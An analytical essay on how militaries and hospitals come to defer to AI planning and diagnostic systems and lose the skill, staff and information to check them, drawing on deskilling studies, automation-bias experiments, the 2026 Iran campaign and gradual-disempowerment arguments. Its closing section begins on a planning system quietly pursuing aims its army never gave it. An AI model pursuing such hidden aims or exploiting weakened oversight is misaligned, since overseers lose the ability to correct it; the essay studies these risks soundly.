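Malpractice law judges a doctor against a reasonably competent colleague. Courts once let doctors defend themselves by showing that they had followed the custom of the profession, but a growing number of states have dropped or weakened that defence. A doctor can be negligent for ignoring a much better technology even if many colleagues ignore it too. The standard can rise quickly. In 1910 a court in Washington state heard that doctors took X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care", and refused to treat the lack of an X-ray as decisive.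 By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could establish a prima facie case of negligence. Automated defibrillators became the standard of care for American first responders in 1988, only about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. Froomkin and colleagues expect diagnostic software to spread more easily than most medical technology, because a clinic only has to send its data to a remote computer.

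Once the software is the standard of care, a doctor who relies on it is fairly safe legally, but one who overrides it takes "a terrible malpractice risk", because if the patient does badly, the record will show that she rejected a more reliable diagnosis. Froomkin and colleagues make an exception for a diagnosis that any reasonable doctor would recognize as absurd. Otherwise, they think most doctors would arguably have a case-level duty to defer to a much better system, ethically as well as legally, even when they believe their own diagnosis is superior.

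The duty then weakens doctors' ability to check the software. Hospitals at first keep all their doctors and pay for the software as well. Insurers want savings, which come from employing fewer doctors, so each remaining doctor reviews more cases a day until she can do little more than check that the software's results are plausible. Students avoid a specialty that seems to have no future, and medical schools spend their money elsewhere.

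The loss of specialists eventually harms the software too. Diagnostic systems learn from images that doctors have labelled. When a sharper scanner is introduced, the developers need newly labelled images, and by then there may be few people left who can label them. If the software also chooses the treatment, its mistakes become harder to find. If it always misreads certain symptoms, for example, every patient with them gets the wrong treatment, and the records contain no correctly treated patients whose outcomes would reveal the mistake.

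The argument is a forecast. Its legal steps have precedents, but the disappearance of specialists was much less certain in 2019, and the evidence that Froomkin and colleagues cite is mixed. In a survey at 17 Canadian medical schools, fear of AI discouraged many students from choosing radiology, but in 2017–18 the share of American applicants seeking training posts in diagnostic radiology was the highest since 2010. The authors also concede that cost-cutting could produce much the same result without pressure from malpractice law.

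Their best evidence for a ratchet comes from an older technology, electronic fetal monitoring, which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labour. Early studies suggested that it would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but patients kept winning malpractice verdicts, and American hospitals still used monitoring in about 85 per cent of births. The legal standard rose because of the early evidence and did not fall when that evidence weakened.

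In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Amelie Berz (2026) argues that a system's better average record is not enough to create a duty to follow it. She writes about English law, in which doctors are negligent only if they fail to act reasonably. Since 1957, courts have generally considered it reasonable to follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, and since 1997 they have also asked whether that opinion has a logical basis. For Berz, what is reasonable depends on what a human decision-maker can understand and act on in the circumstances.

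On her account, duties to use or follow AI arise when both a responsible institution has validated and endorsed the tool, based on adequate information before anyone adopts it, and doctors have the means to interpret its individual outputs. She warns that good average results can hide systematic harm to minority groups, as they might for the hill farmers in the running example.

Berz's conditions would stop the ratchet for tools that nobody can interpret, but would only delay it for tools that met them. English judges already treat guidelines from bodies such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence as strong evidence of reasonable practice, and they expect doctors who depart from them to explain why. If such a body endorsed a diagnostic system for routine use, doctors would probably have to justify overriding it but usually not following it. A doctor with good reasons could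 still override it, but she would have to be confident enough to put those reasons on record.

Soldiers can rarely sue over a battle plan, so in an army the pressure to defer to the AI would come from inquiries and promotion boards. Hardly anyone will investigate the 400 deaths a year that come from following the AI when the staff's plan was better, because nobody sees how the staff's plan would have gone. But if a commander overrides the AI and her column drives into an ambush, the file contains the plan she rejected. She is safer from blame if she defers, even when a scout has just told her that the hill track in the AI's plan has collapsed. Inquiries would remove much of this pressure if they judged both deferring and overriding by what the officer knew and could have found out in time.

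### When the lives saved become the baseline

Suppose that 2,000 people a year died in the command's operations before it adopted the planning system, and that 1,500 die now. Refusing to buy the system would have kept the toll at 2,000, and scrapping it five years later would return the toll to 2,000. Either decision leads to 500 more deaths a year than using the system would, but only a minister who scraps it will face headlines about 500 extra deaths.

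Simpson and Müller argue that governments should settle the question of autonomous weapons early because it is easier to forgo a prospective gain than to make a sacrifice once the benefit has become part of the baseline. They offer this as a psychological principle and don't test it. They mean gains in security, but the principle applies at least as well to lives. Once a system lowers the death toll, everyone comes to expect the lower toll, and restoring human choice then looks like killing people rather than declining to save them.

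This reaction is partly right. People arrange their lives around protection they have come to expect. A family may have stayed in the town because relief columns now usually get through, and soldiers may have enlisted on the understanding that their army takes fewer casualties than it used to. Withdrawing the system could wrong these people in a way that never adopting it would not have. Their claims grow stronger the longer the system is in use.

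But the new baseline can be misleading. The figure of 2,000 deaths comes from before the system arrived, perhaps from a different campaign against a weaker enemy. After five years, nobody knows whether a human staff would still lose 500 more people a year, or 100, or 900. The command can slow this mechanism by announcing from the start that the system is on trial until a fixed date, so that people form fewer expectations. As long as it keeps a competent staff, it can also continue to compare the system's plans with theirs.

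### When plans arrive faster than people can check them

A system that plans quickly lets a command plan more operations. Suppose two officers have 3,000 working hours a year between them to review the system's plans. With 1,000 plans a year, they can give each one three hours. If the system is good enough for the command to mount 10,000 smaller operations, each plan gets 18 minutes. To restore the three hours, the command would need 20 reviewers or would have to cancel nine in ten operations, and cancelling operations that protect people would lead to deaths. At 18 minutes a plan, the officers catch little. Someone will then point out, correctly, that requiring their approval adds little but delay, and propose dropping the requirement.

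Froomkin and colleagues predict the same sequence for doctors who review machine diagnoses. They doubt that a doctor with a large caseload would often catch subtle errors, although she might still be blamed for them.

Checking every machine plan properly is a middle course between human planning and full delegation, and it takes a lot of effort to keep up. *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, an instalment of Volokh's article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how people may abandon a nuanced rule for a simpler one because the nuanced rule is hard to apply and review. The US Supreme Court once came within a vote of dropping the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity was so hard to administer. An order that officers must carefully consider every machine plan is a nuanced rule of this kind, and it could be abandoned for the much simpler rule of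 approving everything.

A possible example is the 2026 US Tomahawk missile strike that killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reports the Pentagon's preliminary finding that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. A fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. US Central Command (CENTCOM) builds target lists with the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence, matches weapons to targets and assesses damage. Adm. Charles Cooper, the head of the command, said that AI let his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Defense One concludes that the process moved too fast for the people who should have verified the target.

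The finding about the building only partly supports that conclusion. An outdated record can lead to deaths without any AI, and slower planners might have trusted the same database. Speed reduces the chances for somebody to look at a recent photograph. Department policy still required people to select every target, but that rule did not prevent the strike.

Review costs can also limit automation. The economist Juan Mateos-Garcia, whom Froomkin and colleagues quote, argues that if supervisors have to check each decision, the wage bill rises with the number of decisions until further automation no longer pays. This works only if the organisation keeps the amount of review per decision fixed. A military command could do that by setting a minimum review time and letting it cap the number of operations, but it would have to keep to the cap even on days when more operations would save more people.

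### When other systems depend on the AI

Others soon start using a planning system's output, and each new use is convenient but makes the system harder to remove. The fuel depot's software reads the system's routes, the medical service places ambulances according to its casualty forecasts, and an ally receives its picture of the front. To remove the system, the command would have to change all of these arrangements, including some that belong to other people.

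Maven shows how such a system can continue after a contributor withdraws. Google worked on its predecessor, Project Maven, but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected to working for the Pentagon. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered Maven's transfer to the Pentagon's chief AI office as a program of record, a status that makes it easier to fund over many years.

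The clearest recent test of how hard it is to remove a military AI system involves Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, which the military used within Maven. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered every federal agency to "immediately cease" using the company's technology. At the time, Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems, according to Axios reporting cited in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*.

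American and Israeli forces began striking Iran on 28 February. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that Central Command used Claude in the strikes to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, hours after Trump's order. Olson adds that Claude was so deeply embedded that replacing it would take months.

The Pentagon missed its end-of-August deadline for removing Anthropic's products. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence about a month later, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that a spokesperson confirmed in October that the department had stopped using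 the company's products. Removal had taken a little over seven months. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that this showed how hard it is to remove such tools once an organisation has integrated them.

The case is weaker evidence of dependence than it first appears. Trump's order allowed the military a six-month phase-out, so using Claude in the first strikes did not defy it. Nobody has publicly explained why the department missed the deadline. Its lawyers were fighting Anthropic in two courts at the time, its analysts may have liked the tool, and a replacement needed clearance for classified networks. Accounts of Claude's importance also conflict. The BBC's sources called it a key tool for sorting huge amounts of information, whereas Defense One described it as an add-on to Maven, much of which predated language models. If Defense One is right,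 the department took seven months to remove a part it could have done without.

The Pentagon changed its AI supplier, and nobody tried to give the work back to people. It signed agreements with Google, xAI and OpenAI during the dispute. In September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that officials were deploying military-tuned models from other developers while they moved classified work off Anthropic's. The case shows that removing one vendor's model is slow but possible. It leaves open whether Central Command could plan a campaign without any such model.

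An army can limit this mechanism by requiring other software to accept plans from any source, including human staff who submit them on a form. Doing this when the connections are new costs much less than adding it later.

### When rivals defer

An enemy who defers to AI may plan faster and leave the other side less time for human checks. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this pressure to act on both firms and states. Companies that keep strict human oversight would probably lose ground to those that cede control to AI, and countries that rely on people for defence might be at a significant disadvantage.

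Suppose, as a worst case, that the planning system benefits the command only by being quicker than the enemy. The table gives invented figures for the command's yearly deaths.

| | Enemy plans with people | Enemy defers to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Command plans with people | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Command defers to AI | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The command saves 500 lives a year by deferring, whatever the enemy does. The enemy faces the same choice, so both defer, and the command again loses 2,000 people a year, as many as before either side had the system. If it alone stopped deferring, it would lose 500 more a year. The argument for deferring in each case is therefore just as strong, although the systems no longer save anyone compared with before they existed.

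Some of the real gains will not depend on the enemy being slower. A system that finds a route around a flooded valley saves the same drivers whatever the enemy uses. It is unknown how much of a real system's advantage does depend on a slower enemy, and what Kulveit and colleagues say about states is a forecast, not a measurement. Speed may also be worth less than armies suppose. In Payne's simulated crises, a deadline made one model far more prone to escalate, so a side that takes time to check may avoid a disaster that its faster rival does not.

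If speed does win battles, the remedy is for both sides to slow down. An agreement to do so would be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can establish that a foreign officer read a plan before approving it. Without such an agreement, the pressure for speed also sustains the other mechanisms, since an army that sets a minimum review time is at a disadvantage in battle.

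### Gradual disempowerment and the objection that institutions reverse course

Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry from single organisations to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. If AI does the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their votes and purchases count for less. AI systems may also pursue existing bad incentives more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use wealth from automation to buy influence over the laws that would restrain them. Eventually people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, even if no AI seeks power.

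Governments have always needed soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. A government that abuses the population its soldiers come from also risks losing their loyalty. Automation weakens both checks. A planning staff is a smaller check of the same kind, since an officer who believes an operation is criminal can object, stall or resign. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent, because governments tend to be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they do not need.

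The paper also describes how a ratchet could start before any AI performs well. People stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, and the resulting skill shortage makes automation more necessary. A staff college might cut its planning course because a new system is due in three years. If the system arrives late or disappoints, the army may have to use it anyway.

Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible". In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios count only the feedback that makes things worse. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back. He cites the historian Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Volokh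 similarly argues that gun registration might energise the people it threatens.

The objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure on one institution spills over into the others that might restrain it. Jedlička does not show that opposition would be strong enough to win. He expects major social conflict over AI, which is a reason to doubt a smooth loss of control but is not very reassuring.

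Institutions do sometimes give up things they rely on. Simpson and Müller mention the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, under which many states renounced anti-personnel landmines that armies had long used. Competitive pressure has since undone part of that change. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, moved to leave the treaty. Google withdrew from Project Maven, but this had little effect on the project. The Pentagon succeeded in removing Claude, though late, because a powerful minister wanted it removed and other suppliers were available.

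These cases show that armies can go back, but they are consistent with the ratchet, which requires only that going back gets harder with each step. Whether an army would go back despite the difficulty depends on how visible the harm is and whether the army has an alternative. Landmines left amputees whom campaigners could photograph, and the armies that gave up mines had other weapons. When a staff slowly stops planning, there is no comparable harm to photograph, though a strike like the one on the school in Minab might provoke the kind of backlash that Jedlička expects. An army that wants to stop relying on AI, and not just change vendors, needs people who can plan, and after ten years of deference it may take years to train them.

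## Losing the ability to check the AI and to manage without it

An army that has deferred to AI for ten years may have lost two abilities, both of which depend on more than skill. It may have nobody who can plan when the network fails, which is a loss of fallback capacity, and nobody who can tell a sound machine plan from a bad one, which is a loss of oversight.

| | Planning without the AI | Checking the AI's plan |
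|---|---|---|
| Skill | Officers can work out a route by hand | Officers can find the flaw in a route they did not build |
| Time | They can finish before the column has to leave | They have long enough to look behind the screen |
| Information | Maps and fuel figures are at hand when the network is down | They can see which reports the plan relies on, and how old those are |
| Authority | Somebody may order a switch to manual planning | They may stop a plan without damaging their careers |
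| Staff | The headquarters has enough planners | The headquarters has enough reviewers |

Deference can quickly remove some of what people need to check the AI or manage without it. A single budget round can abolish planning posts. A software update that stops displaying the reports behind a route can end meaningful review overnight, even if the headquarters has excellent planners. Skill fades more slowly, and its loss is harder to notice.

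A command can measure its fallback capacity directly by switching the system off, giving the staff a problem, and recording how good their plan is and how long it takes. Unless the command ran the same test before the system arrived, it cannot tell whether a poor result is a decline. The DASH trials do not provide this baseline, since they tested human planners only briefly and on unfamiliar problems.

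### Doctors on the days without AI

Some clinics do have a baseline, because they record each doctor's adenoma detection rate. This is the share of colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres were in a randomised trial in which the examination date determined whether the software was on, so the doctors still worked without it on some days. The study compared about three months of these unaided examinations with examinations from the three months before the software arrived. It excluded the first 100 examinations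 at each centre after the software's introduction, while the doctors were getting used to it.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients examined without it afterwards. That is a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). By comparison, a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials cited in the paper found that using AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points.

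The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed to the fall in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. The reasons for referral also shifted somewhat, and more than a third of the patients had no recorded reason. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the growths they missed may mostly have been the less dangerous ones.

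A Norwegian trial suggests otherwise. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The seven inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was not significantly different from the rate before AI.

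Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the software had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that the loss may be temporary. Another possible explanation is that their experienced doctors never came to rely on the software, since it did not raise their detection rate even while they were using it. Because these doctors got little from the software, the trial is a weak test of what happens to experts who do rely on it. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, and the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss.

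The results are compatible if the Polish doctors lost attention rather than skill. A doctor used to working with the software may search less thoroughly on days when it is off, but search properly again once it is permanently removed. That would be reassuring for an army that plans to give up its AI, but much less so for one whose network an enemy has jammed. Its staff would have to plan that same night, in roughly the position of a Polish endoscopist on a day without AI.

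### What pilots keep and what they forget

Airlines have used automation for decades longer than hospitals. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures, working out their position and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

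Airline pilots fly often, but computers do much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, and even those who rarely practised could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well.

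The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. All of them had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 could tune in a beacon correctly, but when navigating without the computer, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults. Pilots often had difficulty recognising the faults.

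Pilots' thoughts wandered from the flight about 20 per cent of the time on autopilot, against 7 per cent when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more under automation did worse on the cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising the computer. This is only a reasonable guess, because it rests on a correlation among 16 pilots.

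The finding about hand-eye skills is disputed. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots flying a manual approach, concluded that automation erodes fine-motor skills too. This dispute matters little for a headquarters, because military planning is almost entirely cognitive. Planners recall steps, track where things are, calculate, and notice when something is wrong.

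### How far this carries over to command

Endoscopists repeat the same task thousands of times, and laboratory tests show them whether the growths they removed were adenomas. A commander may organise the relief of a besieged town once in her career, and she never learns how a different plan would have gone. Evidence from medicine and aviation could therefore overstate or understate how much skill commanders would lose by relying on AI.

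Skill decay could be worse in command. If cognitive skills need frequent practice, officers who seldom practise have little margin, and each plan they hand to the software takes away a larger share of their experience. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that AI undermines in this way what the nineteenth-century military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to see the decisive point of a confused situation at a glance. Officers develop it through education, experience and repeated independent judgment, and those who habitually defer to AI lose the repetition. The argument is plausible but theoretical, and nobody has measured *coup d'œil* before and after an army adopted AI.

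On the other hand, there may be less skill to lose. People become expert by getting feedback, and if commanders get so little of it, some of what they regard as judgment may only be confidence. An army whose staff never planned well loses little fallback capacity by deferring to the AI. In the running example, the half a life the AI saves per decision would then partly reflect how weak the human planners already were.

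The Polish doctors had, on average, trained more than two decades before the software arrived. A lieutenant who joins a headquarters where software already writes the plans has no earlier planning skill to preserve. Researchers cannot detect this loss by studying experienced people, and it will appear only when the last officers who learned to plan without the software retire.

Decline is also hard to detect because commanders practise rarely. The Polish centres could detect a fall of six points because they had hundreds of comparable examinations from both before and after AI was introduced. A command that relieves two towns a year could lose a quarter of its ability without its records showing it.

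### Smaller headquarters

A military can also lose the ability to manage without AI by cutting staff, even if the remaining officers are as skilled as ever. A War on the Rocks commentary argues for using AI to shrink headquarters. Commanders need staffs because they can't absorb all the information about enemy forces, terrain and supplies alone, and staffs spend much of their time collecting data and assembling briefings. If software does this work, a headquarters needs fewer people, vehicles and radios, so it can move more easily and is harder for the enemy to find. The commentary recommends cutting mainly the people who produce information and sparing those with the experience to challenge it.

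Cutting headquarters staff has real benefits, including saved lives, since a headquarters is a target. But suppose the command in the running example has 40 planners who each spend 1,000 hours a year on plans, and each of its 1,000 plans takes 40 hours. With the AI, checking a plan takes five hours, so five officers could do the work, and the command keeps 12 as a precaution. If the network fails, those 12 can produce only 300 plans a year by hand. The command has lost 70 per cent of its fallback capacity, even though its officers' skills are intact.

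A small staff also has fewer people who can take over if the enemy cuts a link or kills a section chief. War on the Rocks adds that an enemy can attack a small staff without touching its software, by feeding the system decoy formations and spoofed signals. With too few analysts left to wonder why a tank battalion has no fuel trucks, the headquarters would quickly process the false picture without questioning it. The commentary proposes trying a smaller staff in one headquarters first, but that trial has not yet taken place, so the danger is still a prediction.

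Military specialties can decline, though. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a moribund career field during the two decades the American military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The decline, which AI did not cause, shows how a military can let a skill it rarely uses deteriorate and then need it for a major air campaign.

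### Automation bias

Oversight can fail even when qualified people look at the AI's recommendation, because automation bias leads them to disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

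These figures do not predict how often AI would mislead radiologists in a hospital. The AI was fake and wrong far more often than real systems are, and no patient depended on the answer. Radiologists in hospitals may take more care, but they may also be less suspicious because they see errors less often.

People can also miss what a system fails to flag. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. Similarly, the officer may be less likely to look for a fifth minefield if the software has marked four on her map.

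Training in how AI works may not be enough to stop people from accepting its errors. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, those given deliberately flawed advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general tendency to rely on advice when uncertain, which human staffs exploit too.

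How easy the advice is to check seems to matter a great deal. An endoscopist can look at the spot the software has marked and judge it for herself in seconds. A campaign plan is harder to check. Sánchez hypothesizes that checking an open-ended conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. If he is right, officers who lose the skill of planning will also lose some of their ability to oversee the AI, even if they review every plan.

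Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians override AI, but in a command the override rate would be ambiguous, since it will fall both when officers stop thinking and when the software improves. The command could test officers better by putting known errors into a sample of plans. If officers reject 40 per cent of the flawed plans and 10 per cent of the sound ones, then on the running example's figures their overrides save 160 lives a year and lose 90. If they later catch only 20 per cent of the flawed plans, the overrides save 80 lives and still lose 90, so the decline in oversight gives the command a sound reason to end overrides altogether.

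Checking plans one by one also hides some failures. Hospitals across the United States used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Each doctor saw alerts only for her own patients, so she had little chance of noticing the pattern.

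### The pace of targeting in the Iran campaign

The 2026 campaign against Iran is the largest known test of AI-assisted targeting. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, by the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven, Central Command's targeting system, suggested which unit should strike each target and could produce a new list within minutes of a strike. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of about 1,000 strikes on the first day.

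Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that the campaign had validated the department's approach. He reported a fourfold increase in users and an eightfold increase in daily AI data consumption, and said that synchronising targeting now took less time. These figures measure how much the military used the system, but not whether anyone properly examined its recommendations.

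The number of targets doesn't prove that officers could not check them. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, which 21 officers could do in an eight-hour shift. Planners can also prepare lists well before a war. But while ten minutes is enough to confirm that a building matches its database entry, it may not be enough to find out whether the entry is true.

### What investigators know about the Minab school

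The missile strike on the girls' school in Minab, on the campaign's first day, was a failure of this sort. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to 175, most of them children. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the former naval site had changed and recorded this in an intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the military's official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

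US military doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command used it here. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign.

AI's part in the strike is uncertain. Klare writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but also that it is unclear whether AI played a role. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they blamed on "human error in wartime".

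So Minab is weak evidence that deference to AI wore down anyone's skill, and better evidence that oversight depends on information. An officer with time, training and full authority to refuse could still have approved the strike, because the one fact that would have made her refuse was in a different system. More review time would have helped only if she had used it to look beyond the database.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

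In September 2026 CNN reported that, during the war, the American military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Keating's account of the story, this belief came from an "entirely false" intelligence report by an analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air when somebody discovered the error. One of CNN's sources believed the incident had almost started a war.

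Keating calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but the CNN report did not explain exactly how the analyst had used AI or how the error came to light. The analyst may have trusted a wrong answer or misread a correct one. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources.

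Oversight eventually worked, since nobody boarded the ship, but only after several people had presumably accepted the report and passed it on. The planes left little time to find the mistake. If overseers usually catch errors this late, some will get through. Five days after the CNN story, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers had written to defence officials, concerned that the department was prioritising adopting AI over governing it.

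### Approval without control

Two days before the CNN story, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists the erosion of "meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among the concerns. According to Oliverio, Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, told the commission that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and the ethicist Joe Chapa raised the shrinking time for decisions, the need for auditable systems, and the difficulty of tracing AI's role in civilian deaths.

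The witnesses' point about tracing is hard to dismiss after Minab and the Chinese ship, although they gave arguments rather than measurements and several came from human rights campaign groups. If an army does not record what the software recommended and what the officer looked at before agreeing, a later inquiry cannot establish whether she exercised any control.

The most direct allegation of empty approval concerns Israel. The magazine +972 reported that in the early days of the Gaza war, soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members as targets, although it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Just Security cites reports that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions. If these reports are accurate, a reviewer doing the job properly would have had to reject up to one target in ten.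 An army could check its own approval records against that rate.

### New skills and machine checkers

Supporters of automation reply that people have always traded old skills for new ones. Officers may forget how to calculate fuel tables but become good at questioning a plan's assumptions, and War on the Rocks describes their job as shifting from building the analysis to questioning it. Medicine offers some support for the trade. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), which covered only six doctors, found that endoscopists trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those trained conventionally.

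In both cases the software marks something that the doctor can inspect. There is much less evidence that people learn to question open-ended advice, and the trial in which AI-trained doctors still went wrong on flawed advice is some evidence that they don't. The officers who would question such advice today also learned to recognize bad plans by writing plans, and it is unclear how their successors will learn to do so.

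Losing skills to automation is riskier for an army than for an airline, because an army's enemy is trying to make its network fail, and will do so at the worst moment. Pilots can safely stop practising with radio beacons, because flight computers seldom fail and other aids remain.

The loss also depends on how an army divides up the work. Sigurd Hovd, in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (edited by Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023), argues that military virtues are partly made up of professional roles and institutions, so these are the most likely source of ethical deskilling. On this view, an officer whose job is to click through a queue will lose judgment that she could keep, using the same software, if her job were to question the options and choose among them.

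AI may also help people check AI. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. Several human reviews did not flag the school in Minab, but such a check might have. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-reviews the underlying intelligence before making recommendations.

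A checker that relies on the same database as the planner will repeat the database's errors. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry about a broader version of this problem, which they call "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders who all use similar models overlook the same surprises and deceptions. Machine-written explanations may not solve the problem either. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase users' trust without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI had not marked, officers may also look less hard at targets that the checker has not flagged.

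A machine checker is therefore most useful when it brings in evidence the planning system lacked, such as last week's satellite photograph, and shows it to an officer who can judge it herself. Even an excellent checker would do little to preserve the ability to manage without the AI, because jamming that disables the planning system will probably disable the checker too.

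## Losing the ability to notice misalignment

An officer may notice that a plan relies on a bombed bridge or an outdated photograph, yet be unable to tell that the planning system is pursuing an aim her army never gave it, because a misaligned plan need not contain any mistake.

### Why misalignment can look like good planning

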